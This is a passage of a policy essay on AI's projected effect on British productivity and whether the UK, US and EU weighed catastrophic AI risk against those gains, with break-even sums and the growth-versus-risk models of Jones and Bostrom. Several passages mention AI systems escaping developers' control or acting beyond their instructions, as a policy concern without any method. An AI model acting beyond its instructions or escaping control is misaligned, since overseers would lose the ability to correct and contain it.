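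Hill and Stein (2026) had a cleaner comparison, between proteins whose structures were already known when Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2 and proteins whose structures were not. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, so it helped most with the second group. Basic research on that group then increased relative to research on the first. This is good evidence that AI can change what scientists work on, in this case by drawing them towards neglected subjects. The study doesn't measure any gain in output per hour, and medicines that come out of the research will take years to add to GDP.

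### How the official estimates moved

British ministers began 2025 citing the IMF's estimate of a gain of up to 1.5 percentage points a year, but by November they had switched to the OECD's 0.4 to 1.3. In July 2026, Bellon and colleagues at the IMF published an estimate for Britain that looks much lower, at 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year. They took that range from work by Misch and others on Europe.

Much of the drop is a change of unit. The IMF's new range is for TFP, and the 1.5 was for labour productivity, which also counts the extra investment that a TFP gain brings. Once firms have finished investing, the relation is roughly:

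labour productivity gain ≈ TFP gain ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

If capital earns a third of national income, 0.1 to 0.5 points of TFP become 0.15 to 0.75 points of labour productivity. The OECD's TFP and labour productivity ranges for the United States differ by about the same proportion. The conversion holds only in the long run, not during a building boom.

| When | Who | AI's boost to British growth, points a year | Measure |
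|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | UK government, citing the IMF | Up to 1.5 | Labour productivity |
| June 2026 | UK government, citing the OECD | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity |
| July 2026 | Bellon and colleagues | 0.1–0.5 | TFP |
| July 2026 | The same, converted | 0.15–0.75 | Labour productivity |
| October 2026 | OBR | 0.2 by the medium term | Labour productivity |

The TFP part of the IMF's 2024 best case, about 0.4 points a year, is within the 2026 range. This suggests that IMF economists are not much more pessimistic about the technology than they were in 2024, but they no longer assume that all British firms will adopt it and that investment on that scale will follow.

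Bellon and colleagues are frank about how little anyone knows. The estimates they reviewed run from under 1 percent to 35 percent over a decade, and they call most studies of the whole economy "essentially theoretical". It is easy to see where such a range comes from. They found estimates of the share of tasks AI could support running from 23 to 80 percent, and gains per task from 15 to 55 percent. Put the low ends into the task formula with Acemoglu's adoption rate and labour share, and the high ends with adoption by every firm, treating the gains as cost savings:

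0.23 × 0.23 × 0.15 × 0.57 ≈ 0.005

0.80 × 1.00 × 0.55 × 0.57 ≈ 0.25

The results are 0.5 percent and 25 percent, a fiftyfold difference, and each input has some published support.

The economists also modelled AI adoption in Britain and found that halving regulatory constraints and training more people in AI skills would together raise the output gains by two-thirds. This is a larger effect than most policies have, though the gains would still be small.

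The OBR has to commit to a single estimate, and in October 2026 it gave a low one. It estimated that AI would add 0.2 points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, with the size and timing "highly uncertain". Its forecast for underlying TFP growth, 0.8 percent in 2030, had not changed since November 2025. That month it cut its productivity growth forecast to 0.7 percent for 2026, rising to 1.0 percent in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). The latest forecast has productivity growth reaching 1.1 percent in 2031, and the improvement comes mainly from stronger business investment.

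The OBR, the government's official forecaster, therefore expects half the lowest rate that ministers quote. Even if AI had added the full 0.2 points every year since 2024, the gain would be worth about £34 billion in 2030, compared with the government's estimate of £55–140 billion. The OBR's shorter horizon explains part of the gap in rates, since it looks only five years ahead, while the OECD's rates are averages over ten years, with faster adoption towards the end. It doesn't explain the gap in money, because the government's figures are also for 2030. Jonathan Haskel, whose central estimate of AI's boost was about 0.3 points a year for Europe, now sits on the three-member committee responsible for the forecast.

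The OBR calculated in November 2025 that productivity growth half a percentage point above its forecast would cut annual borrowing by around £50 billion by 2030–31, and growth half a point below would add £40 billion. A chancellor who budgeted on the OECD's middle scenario could plan to spend much more than the OBR's forecast would support.

In June 2026 ministers announced an AI Economics Institute to collect better evidence of AI's effect on jobs and growth, using data that businesses promised to share. Its chair is Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize with Acemoglu.

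### Are the estimates out of date?

Most of the studies behind these numbers measured AI from 2023 and 2024, and AI has improved a lot since. This seems to me the best argument against the low estimates.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that low forecasts generally consider only the capabilities of models such as GPT-4 and leave out later advances. On one test of general ability across ten kinds of thinking, GPT-4 scored 27 percent in 2023, and GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, scored 57 percent in 2025.

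Better models would raise the share of tasks exposed and the saving on each, both inputs in the task formula. They might also raise adoption, since a tool that finishes a whole job is worth more effort to install than one that drafts an email. Bellon and colleagues also think current estimates could be too low, because AI may speed up innovation itself.

O'Neill and colleagues extrapolate from the length of task that AI can complete, which has been doubling about every seven months. If that continues, models in 2030 will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure doesn't translate directly into economic value. An assistant who can work alone for eight hours is more useful than one who can manage four, though probably not twice as useful. The tasks also come mostly from software, and O'Neill and colleagues concede that the trend may not carry over to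 real-world work.

AI capabilities have already improved a great deal, with little sign of it in the productivity statistics. Optimists answer that firms took decades to rearrange their factories around electric motors. That is reasonable, but if reorganising around AI takes as long, better models in 2026 are weak evidence of higher growth by 2030, the date British ministers chose.

Forecasts of the technology have moved faster than forecasts of the economy. In a 2023 survey, computer scientists gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In a smaller 2024 survey of AI researchers, 63 percent expected AGI within 20 years. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. CBO and the OBR attribute only 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points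 of annual growth to AI, respectively.

O'Neill and colleagues think the two groups disagree mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. They themselves want rich countries to stop pursuing growth, and regard an explosion of output as an environmental danger. Their explanation is probably right, so neither group can settle the argument with better productivity data. An economist can accept every figure for 2026 and still expect explosive growth in the 2030s if AGI arrives and nothing holds it back.

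### What could hold back much faster growth

AI will take over some steps of a research project long before others, and the remaining steps could limit how much research speeds up. Suppose AI takes over half the work in a typical project and does it 1,000 times as fast. If every project still needs the other half done at the old speed, projects take about half as long and research output doubles. A faster AI could not raise output beyond that.

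But perhaps researchers can use more of the fast steps to make up for the slow ones, for example by running thousands of simulations so that they need fewer experiments. In the model that Bazzichi and colleagues use, research effort then rises by the speed-up raised to the power of the share automated:

1,000^0.5 ≈ 32

The same AI doing the same half of the work raises research output 2-fold or 32-fold, depending on how well one kind of work can replace another (the elasticity of substitution). Jones and Tonetti assume this elasticity is below one, so the slow, human part of the work limits growth in their model. Aghion and other co-authors similarly found in 2017 that automating research could in principle produce a singularity, or growth that speeds up without limit, but that the parts of the economy that are hard to improve would limit growth.

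Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist but dispute how long they last. In the strict case above, automating 50 percent of the work doubles output, automating 90 percent raises it about tenfold, and automating 99 percent raises it about 90-fold. A bottleneck that keeps shrinking limits growth much less than a fixed one, so a singularity remains possible in their model. Nobody has good evidence yet on how quickly AI will get through the last few percent of research work, such as waiting for cells to grow or persuading patients to join a trial.

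Bazzichi and colleagues model a separate effect, in which AI changes the kind of research companies choose. A company invests in risky, radical research because success gives it a lead over its rivals. If AI helps the rivals too, the lead doesn't last as long, and the company may prefer safe, incremental projects. In their model, a little automation leads companies to do more radical research, but beyond a certain point more automation can have the opposite effect. Overall growth may keep rising because innovations come more often, or it may slow if they become small enough.

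The productivity figures for 2026 aren't enough to distinguish between these models, because explosive growth would start small. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and that contribution doubled every year, the economy would look the same today as the one Acemoglu projects. But AI would be adding 1.6 points by 2030, a little more than British ministers promised in January 2025, and nearly 13 by 2033.

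## Did any government set catastrophic risk against the projected gains?

None of the opportunity-first plans of 2025 compares the expected gains from AI with the expected cost of a catastrophe, and neither do the growth estimates that ministers and the White House published afterwards. Britain, the United States and the EU all have official methods for including unlikely disasters in a decision, but officials have to use them mainly for spending and regulation, and a strategy paper usually counts as neither. One paragraph in Clifford's report comes closest to such a comparison.

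### Clifford's asymmetric bet

Clifford wrote that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, though he thought experts on balance expected rapid progress to continue. He said the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". He called investing in AI a "crucial asymmetric bet", meaning that Britain could gain far more than it could lose.

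The passage compares two mistakes, investing too much and investing too little. If Britain invests and progress slows, it still has useful infrastructure and trained people, but if it holds back and progress continues, other countries will make the important decisions about the technology.

| What happens | Britain invests heavily | Britain invests little |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | Large benefits from today's AI | Not discussed |
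| AI keeps advancing | A stake in the technology and influence over it | Decisions made abroad |
| AI keeps advancing and causes a catastrophe | Not discussed | Not discussed |

Clifford gives no figures for these outcomes and no footnote for his judgement, though he signals that it is a judgement by using the word "seem".

A good argument for leaving out the last row is that Britain has a small share of the world's computing power, so building more data centres would hardly change the chance of a global disaster. If the loss is the same in both columns, it can't affect the choice between them. This argument works well for data centres and for getting firms to use AI, but less well for the plan's third part, which is to have British companies at the frontier of AI development. Another frontier company could add to the pressure to move fast, or it could be more careful than its rivals. Clifford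 hopes for influence over safety but doesn't discuss the added pressure.

He also wrote that the computing power used to train leading models would probably grow about 10,000-fold between 2024 and 2029, and that on recent trends AI would by then be a "dominant factor" in national security. Those forecasts are a strong reason, for anyone who accepts them, to consider what could go wrong.

### The law that never came

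In recommendation 23, on the AI Safety Institute, Clifford told ministers to quickly clarify how they would regulate the most advanced models, and to make protecting the Institute's expertise and working relationships a top priority of any such rules. In its reply to this recommendation, the government promised to consult in spring 2025 on a law for "critical risks" and said it also intended to make the Institute a statutory body.

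Ministers had made a similar promise in the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. About twenty months later, Computer Weekly complained in *The upcoming King's Speech* that there had been "no bill, no consultation and very little comment". The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, had no AI bill either, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test new products under temporarily relaxed rules, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) explains.

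The UK government returned to the subject on 12 October in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. In it, Narayan (2026) described "loss of control" as a risk and said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own products. Narayan also announced plans for responding to incidents caused by AI agents and said the government was considering ways to strengthen a cyber security bill already before the Lords. The UK had no law on frontier models. Breese (2026) reported on 8 October, in the openDemocracy article *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree which risks any rules should address.

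MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pressed the government on this question in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps. The first was that nobody had defined which harms or levels of risk are acceptable, which leaves a cost-benefit comparison without a standard to apply.

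The MPs' own opening chapter has the same imbalance as the government's papers. They put figures on "the prize": up to £38 billion of extra output each year, and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. They describe "the peril" in words, such as the head of MI5's warning about rogue actors' interest in biological weapons. (The £400 billion is a new calculation that happens to match Google's. The top of the OECD's range, 1.3 points a year for ten years, adds about 14 percent to an economy of £2.9 trillion.)

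On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI and said independent testing before release should not be legally required. Britain's formal position at the end of 2026 was therefore weaker than the promise of January 2025.

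Dropping the law also removed the best occasion to weigh catastrophic risk against the projected gains. British departments normally have to publish an assessment of costs and benefits when they propose significant regulation, but not when they decide against it.

### Washington and the Paris speech

Vice President Vance set the American tone at the Paris summit in February 2025, five months before the US plan came out, when he said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Washington Examiner, *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'*). The Journal quoted his prediction that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Weeks earlier, President Trump had repealed Biden's order on AI's national security risks, as ABC 17 News noted.

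Vance argued that strict rules could kill a young industry, and that large established companies may welcome safety rules because small rivals can't afford to follow them. He also said that safety would remain a concern. The free-market R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology before its harms are proven.

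Critics replied that the danger was too large to set aside. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported their warning that the international split over AI could secure human progress for generations or "set the stage for its downfall". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. Anthropic might gain from rules that burden smaller companies, which is a reason to check Amodei's claims carefully but doesn't rebut them.

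The White House plan that followed is less dismissive of risk than the speech. In one area it even proposes a mandatory rule, which would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Officials evidently thought the danger of an engineered pathogen justified a burden on researchers.

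In the April 2026 version of its economic case, the White House explained its narrow focus by saying that AI's future impact is uncertain, so the chapter would concentrate on data "that can be measured today". But three pages later, the chapter included a table of GDP estimates for ten years ahead.

### Brussels

The EU has the strictest law on severe AI risks, but it didn't weigh those risks against the projected gains either. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with making biological weapons and loss of human control. The Commission's strategies of April and October 2025 rely on the Act to deal with such risks and don't estimate their probability or cost.

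The European Commission carried out an impact assessment, its formal study of a proposal's likely effects, when it drafted the AI Act in 2021. It estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, or around 4 percent. But the European Parliament and the member states added the chapter on general-purpose models later, during negotiations, so the part of the Act most concerned with catastrophe never had a Commission impact assessment.

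The Commission didn't prepare a full impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus. It described the changes as targeted and instead published a staff working document, which is largely about the cost of compliance, the source of the promised savings. The lack of a full assessment matters less for catastrophic risk, because the Omnibus postponed duties on AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education and left the rules on systemic risk in place. But the postponed duties also cover some AI that helps run critical infrastructure, where a failure could be serious.

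In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared earlier fast-tracked proposals on other subjects. The Commission argues that urgent simplification can't wait for the full procedure. That argument is harder to accept for a law that postpones safeguards, because whether to move quickly or check first depends on how much harm the safeguards would prevent.

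### What the appraisal rules ask for

The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for judging policies, was in force when Clifford reported. It covers proposals on spending, tax, regulation and the use of public assets. Officials are supposed to multiply the cost of each risk by its probability and include the result, so a 1 percent chance of losing £10 billion counts as a cost of £100 million. If they can't estimate an important input, they can work out its "switching value", the value at which the decision would change. For AI, that would be the probability of catastrophe at which the expected losses equal the projected gains.

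The Green Book even has an allowance for catastrophe, inside the rate at which the Treasury marks down future gains:

3.5% a year = 0.5% (impatience) + 1% (catastrophe) + 2% (people will be richer later)

The 1 percent stands for events, such as a major war, that would wipe out or transform a project's returns. Taken literally, it implies nearly a 10 percent chance of such an event within a decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096), but it is a convention rather than a forecast. Because it is the same for every project, a policy that raises the chance of disaster gets the same discount rate as one that lowers it, and any difference would have to appear elsewhere in the appraisal.

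Clifford was an outside adviser and his report wasn't a spending proposal, so the Green Book applied only later, when the government acted on individual recommendations. In January 2025, for example, officials said they would begin a business case for a new supercomputer. But a single supercomputer is unlikely to change the risk of a catastrophe measurably, so officials could appraise every project in the plan correctly without ever weighing catastrophic risk against the projected gains.

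The American equivalent is Circular A-4, the federal guidance on analysing major regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should formally analyse probabilities when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year. When agencies can't value a benefit, it suggests a threshold calculation of how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for counter-terrorism rules, where nobody knows the probability of an attack.

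The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, with more guidance on long-term effects and on people's willingness to pay extra to avoid large risks. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 one, in the same executive order that the AI plan cites as its authority for removing rules that hinder AI. The 2003 version also covers uncertain and severe harms, so officials could still weigh them against the gains. But neither version applies to strategies, so the White House could publish the AI plan without any analysis.

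The Commission's Better Regulation guidelines, last revised in 2021, call for an impact assessment when an initiative is likely to have significant effects and the Commission has a real choice between options. A strategy that mainly announces later proposals normally does not have one.

The strategies therefore broke no rules, but the rules require a government to justify a new restriction on AI and not a decision to speed AI up. This makes sense for most products, whose makers bear much of the loss if they fail, but less sense when the worst outcome would mostly harm people who had no part in the decision.

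### How risk registers rate AI

Britain's National Risk Register already scores unlikely disasters on a grid of likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition gave a pandemic a 5 to 25 percent chance within five years and put it in the highest impact band, which starts at about 1,000 deaths. It classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that makes other dangers worse, and gave it no score. The next edition came out in the same week as Clifford's plan and still did not place AI on the grid as a separate risk.

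The approach has some logic, because if a terrorist uses AI to make a pathogen, the register's entry on biological attacks should already cover the result. But no existing entry covers an AI system that escapes its developers' control, and by October 2026 the government's AI minister was telling Parliament to prepare for systems that act beyond their instructions.

The United States came closer to an official assessment. A 2022 law required the Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic threats, including AI, and the research organisation RAND published a study for it in October 2024. RAND treated AI largely as something that makes other dangers worse, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and found AI's risks highly uncertain. The 2025 plan doesn't cite the study. In the EU, member states prepare their own risk assessments and the Commission summarises them.

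### Is the risk somebody else's job?

One reason to leave catastrophic risk out of a growth plan is that other institutions are working on it. Britain has the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), with more than 100 technical specialists. Reynolds says Britain also relies on regulators in each industry (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). The United States has a federal centre that tests models, and the EU has the AI Act.

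These bodies do valuable work, but the British ones have limited powers. The Institute isn't a regulator, and it sees new models because companies choose to show them. Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government just to keep that access. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that the government had focused on growth while taking important steps on some risks, especially to national security.

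Even if each of these bodies did its job perfectly, somebody would still have to weigh the risks against the gains. When the Department for Transport appraises a new road, it estimates the deaths and injuries, gives them a value in pounds and includes them in the same sum as the time drivers save. Nobody in Whitehall seems to have had the task of doing this for AI.

### Unknown probabilities

*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. A government spokesperson told the Lords in January 2026 that without shared scientific understanding, governments "risk underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation" (*AI Systems*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). In late November the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that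 how far this would go was "highly uncertain". Burnham read the passage aloud, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

This is the best of the official reasons. Economists can start a growth estimate from experiments with real workers, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to draw on, so a published probability of catastrophe could look far more reliable than it is.

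Yet Narayan called the growth estimates "hugely uncertain" and still gave Parliament a range. Officials could have published a range for the risk too, or a threshold that doesn't require a probability. Officials who worry about "overcorrecting" are also assuming something about how large the danger is.

### Would a rival go ahead anyway?

Reynolds told the BBC that no country could pass an effective AI law on its own, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quoted him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. The White House makes a stronger version of the argument, that China wins if America slows down.

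The argument is correct for Britain, because an appraisal should count only the difference a policy makes. If Britain stopped using AI and everyone else carried on, the global risk would barely fall and Britain would lose the gains. The argument applies less clearly to the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The American plan says that the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have later. If so, American decisions affect how soon the dangerous capabilities arrive.

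The cost also depends on the policy. A pause would cost Britain a great deal, but a legal duty to let the Institute test models before release might cost little, and the models could still be sold afterwards. Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A few days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

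Reynolds could have estimated what losing access would cost. The government's figure for the gain from AI in 2030 gives a rough ceiling, and the loss would be smaller because firms could keep using older models and freely downloadable ones, many of them Chinese. He would also have needed to estimate the probability that American companies would withdraw from the British market over a testing rule. Without that, his warning rests on a risk he had not quantified, like the warnings he was rejecting. The Guardian reported that officials feared the Institute would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created, which would make Britain less safe as well as poorer. That is a serious worry, and one reason MPs want an international convention.

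Ministers also argue that AI makes people safer. Narayan reported that two trial programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 security weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments. These benefits are real and belong in any fair comparison with the risks. But the same ability to find weaknesses helps attackers, and the Institute found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. Fixing government software also does little about a loss of control over AI. If ministers think AI reduces catastrophic risk on balance, publishing the comparison would strengthen their case.

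## What happens to the sums when catastrophic risk is counted?

Officials could have compared AI's projected gains with the risk of a catastrophe by calculating a break-even probability, which the Green Book calls a switching value. The calculation takes one multiplication and one division.

### The break-even sum

The current edition of the UK government's manual, *The Green Book* (2026), tells officials to price risks to life, since leaving them out "would effectively treat human safety as having zero value". The price, called the value of a prevented fatality, reflects what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £22.64 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2,264,000 to prevent an average of one death. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives that figure as the cost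 of a fatal injury in 2025 prices.

Britain has about 69 million people:

69 million × £2.264 million ≈ £156 trillion

£47 billion ÷ £156 trillion ≈ 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000

If AI adds the £47 billion a year that ministers quoted in January 2025, but also adds more than a 3 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone in Britain, the expected losses are larger than the gains. The break-even chance rises to 16 in 10,000 if the gain is £250 billion a year, the average that the underlying IMF scenario implies. Per resident, the two gains are about £680 and £3,600 a year.

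The same method can estimate the cost of smaller catastrophes. The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and cost the United States nearly 4 percent of GDP. The first row below applies those proportions to Britain, and the others count deaths only.

| Catastrophe | Cost to Britain | Break-even chance per year, £47 billion gain | Break-even chance per year, £250 billion gain |
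|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as Covid-19 | £585 billion | 8% | 43% |
| Kills a tenth of the population | £15.6 trillion | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Kills everyone | £156 trillion | 0.03% | 0.16% |

AI would have to cause a disaster as bad as Covid about every twelve years to cancel even the smaller gain. Someone who worries about AI-assisted pandemics but thinks extinction is impossible could therefore accept the government's optimism, unless they expect something much worse than Covid.

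The sum probably favours AI too much in two ways. It counts all extra output as benefit, although most of the gain in the IMF's best case comes from extra investment, which somebody has to pay for. It also uses an official price per life that is meant for small changes in risk, and most people would want far more than a hundred times as much money to accept a hundred times the danger. American agencies use about $10 million per life, more than three times the British figure, which would lower the break-even chance for £47 billion to about 1 in 10,000.

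### Only the difference a policy makes

The biggest weakness of the sum is that it weighs all the gains from AI against all the risk, as if one minister could accept or refuse them all together. A proper appraisal would count only the changes in growth and risk that a policy itself causes.

Suppose subsidised training and quicker planning permission add £10 billion a year to output. Dividing by £156 trillion gives a break-even rise in the yearly risk of about 1 in 16,000. Training accountants to use chatbots, or building a few more data centres in Wales, seems unlikely to raise the risk that much. Most of Clifford's plan probably passes this test, even for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous, though the case for British frontier companies is less clear.

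The test also favours cheap safety rules. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly Jones's baseline of 1 percent over a decade. A law requiring tests before release, costing £1 billion a year, would be worth it if it removed about 0.6 percent of that risk. If the law also drove American companies away, as Reynolds warned, and Britain lost a tenth of the £120 billion that the government expects from AI in 2030, it would have to remove about 8 percent of the risk. One medium-sized country would struggle to do that, so the case for the law depends heavily on how likely the companies are to leave.

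British appraisal also counts only people who live in the United Kingdom. A measure that cost Britain £10 billion a year and lowered the yearly risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000 would fail, because the benefit to British people would be worth only about £1.6 billion. The benefit to all 8.2 billion people, using the British value per life, would be worth about £186 billion. Every country could do its own sum correctly, reject the measure and end up worse off than if they had all agreed to it. This is the usual case for a treaty, but it doesn't answer the objection that one country can't do much alone unless a treaty is possible. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a blog post, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if".

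### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

The break-even sum treats every extra pound as equally valuable. Economists normally assume that extra income matters less to people as they get richer, and this assumption affects the result more than almost anything else. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows why, using a model in which AI speeds up growth but might kill everyone.

Economists use a number, usually written γ (gamma), to describe how quickly extra income loses value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite income would add only twice as much wellbeing as the next doubling.

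In the first version of his model, Jones lets society run the AI for as long as it likes. Each year brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction. It makes sense to continue as long as:

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly chance of extinction

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10, so society should start. The left side rises as people get richer, because they value their lives more relative to their consumption, and society should stop when it reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and society has run a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, with a 57 percent rise in consumption and a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side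 falls to 5, and society should never start, for either value of γ. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration.

In the second version, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI, and in return grows faster for good. The highest acceptable risk is:

1 − (lifetime wellbeing without AI ÷ lifetime wellbeing with AI)

Under Jones's assumptions, a year of life is worth 7 − (1 ÷ consumption), with today's consumption set at 1 and γ at 2. The total over a life, with a 1 percent yearly death rate and later years counting slightly less, is 325 with ordinary 2 percent growth and 341.7 with 10 percent growth. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9 percent.

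The same formula can be applied to the projections that governments have quoted. The table below gives results for γ = 2 and γ = 1.3, the value the Green Book uses to compare money going to richer and poorer households. The first three rows use figures Jones did not consider, and the first two generously assume that the whole gain arrives at once.

| What AI delivers | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1.3 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
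|---|---|---|
| Economy 1.6% larger (top of Acemoglu's range) | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Economy 16% larger (IMF's best case for Britain) | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Growth 1.5 points a year faster, for ever | 5.3% | 2.1% |
| Growth of 10% a year | 15% | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 27% | 7.1% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 38% | 29% |

If γ is 3, the limit is 1.9 percent for 10 percent growth and 2.6 percent for infinite consumption.

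On these figures, the gains that ministers promised justify a one-time risk of at most about 1.6 percent. That doesn't settle whether ministers were wrong to pursue those gains. AI that makes the economy 16 percent larger is presumably much less capable than AI that brings 10 percent growth every year, and less likely to kill everyone. Jones makes the same point about the extremes, that AI is most dangerous in the world where it also transforms living standards. A government can't fairly weigh the growth forecast for modest AI against the risk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), or the growth forecast for superintelligence against the risk of modest AI.

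People also differ in how much they gain from extra consumption. The poor gain more, so in Jones's model they should accept larger risks than the rich. This makes it hard to set a single acceptable level of risk for the whole world.

### Lives saved by AI medicine

The last row of the table is the best argument for accepting a large risk. If AI halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when γ is 3. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) argues that each person dies from cancer or from AI, so only the total risk matters, and that longer life doesn't lose value the way a fourth television does.

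British appraisal would give a similar result. Cutting the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would prevent about 69,000 deaths a year, worth £156 billion at the official value of a prevented death. That is more than the government's central estimate of what AI will add to output in 2030. None of the official growth projections includes this gain, so on this point critics of opportunity-first policy may be underestimating AI's benefits as much as the policy's supporters underestimate the danger.

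However, Jones's model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age, so preventing a death saves as many years of life as a death from AI would take away. In fact, most people who die are old. A cure for cancer might give a 75-year-old another ten years, whereas extinction would take about 40 from the average Briton. On those numbers, medicine would have to prevent four deaths to offset each expected death from AI, and the £156 billion falls to about £39 billion. The objection doesn't apply if AI slows ageing, but that is a much bigger promise than better cancer drugs.

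The type of AI that produces the medicine also matters. Nobody seriously expects tools like AlphaFold2 to escape human control. If they can deliver most of the medical gains, society can have those gains without accepting the risk from more general systems.

### What does delay cost?

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take AI risk seriously, now argues that waiting is dangerous too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

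Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep their death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. They would then live about 1,400 years. Launching at once raises life expectancy if:

(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If AI adds only 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33 percent. The 97 percent limit also assumes that people value the year 3000 as much as next year. If they value each year 3 percent less than the one before, the limit falls to about 44 percent.

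Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom's results on timing are more useful. He assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as:

yearly fall in AI risk > yearly chance of dying while waiting × chance that the launch succeeds

His recommended waits, without discounting, include these:

| Share of the risk that safety research removes each year | AI risk now: 5% | AI risk now: 20% | AI risk now: 50% |
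|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

At a 3 percent discount rate, society should never launch if the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent and research makes no progress. For many settings, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

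The short waits depend heavily on Bostrom's assumption that people with 40 years left face a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's population. People have 40 years left on average because most of them will die late, while his model has many of them dying early. With a 0.75 percent death rate in his formula, the wait for a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress rises from 8 months to about 11 years, or nearer nine if the rate averaged 1 percent as people now alive grew older. Bostrom's method may therefore support a much longer pause than his tables do.

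Even if superintelligence would end all deaths the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of less than 1 percent of the people now alive. If that delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, it would save more of them in expectation than would die because of it.

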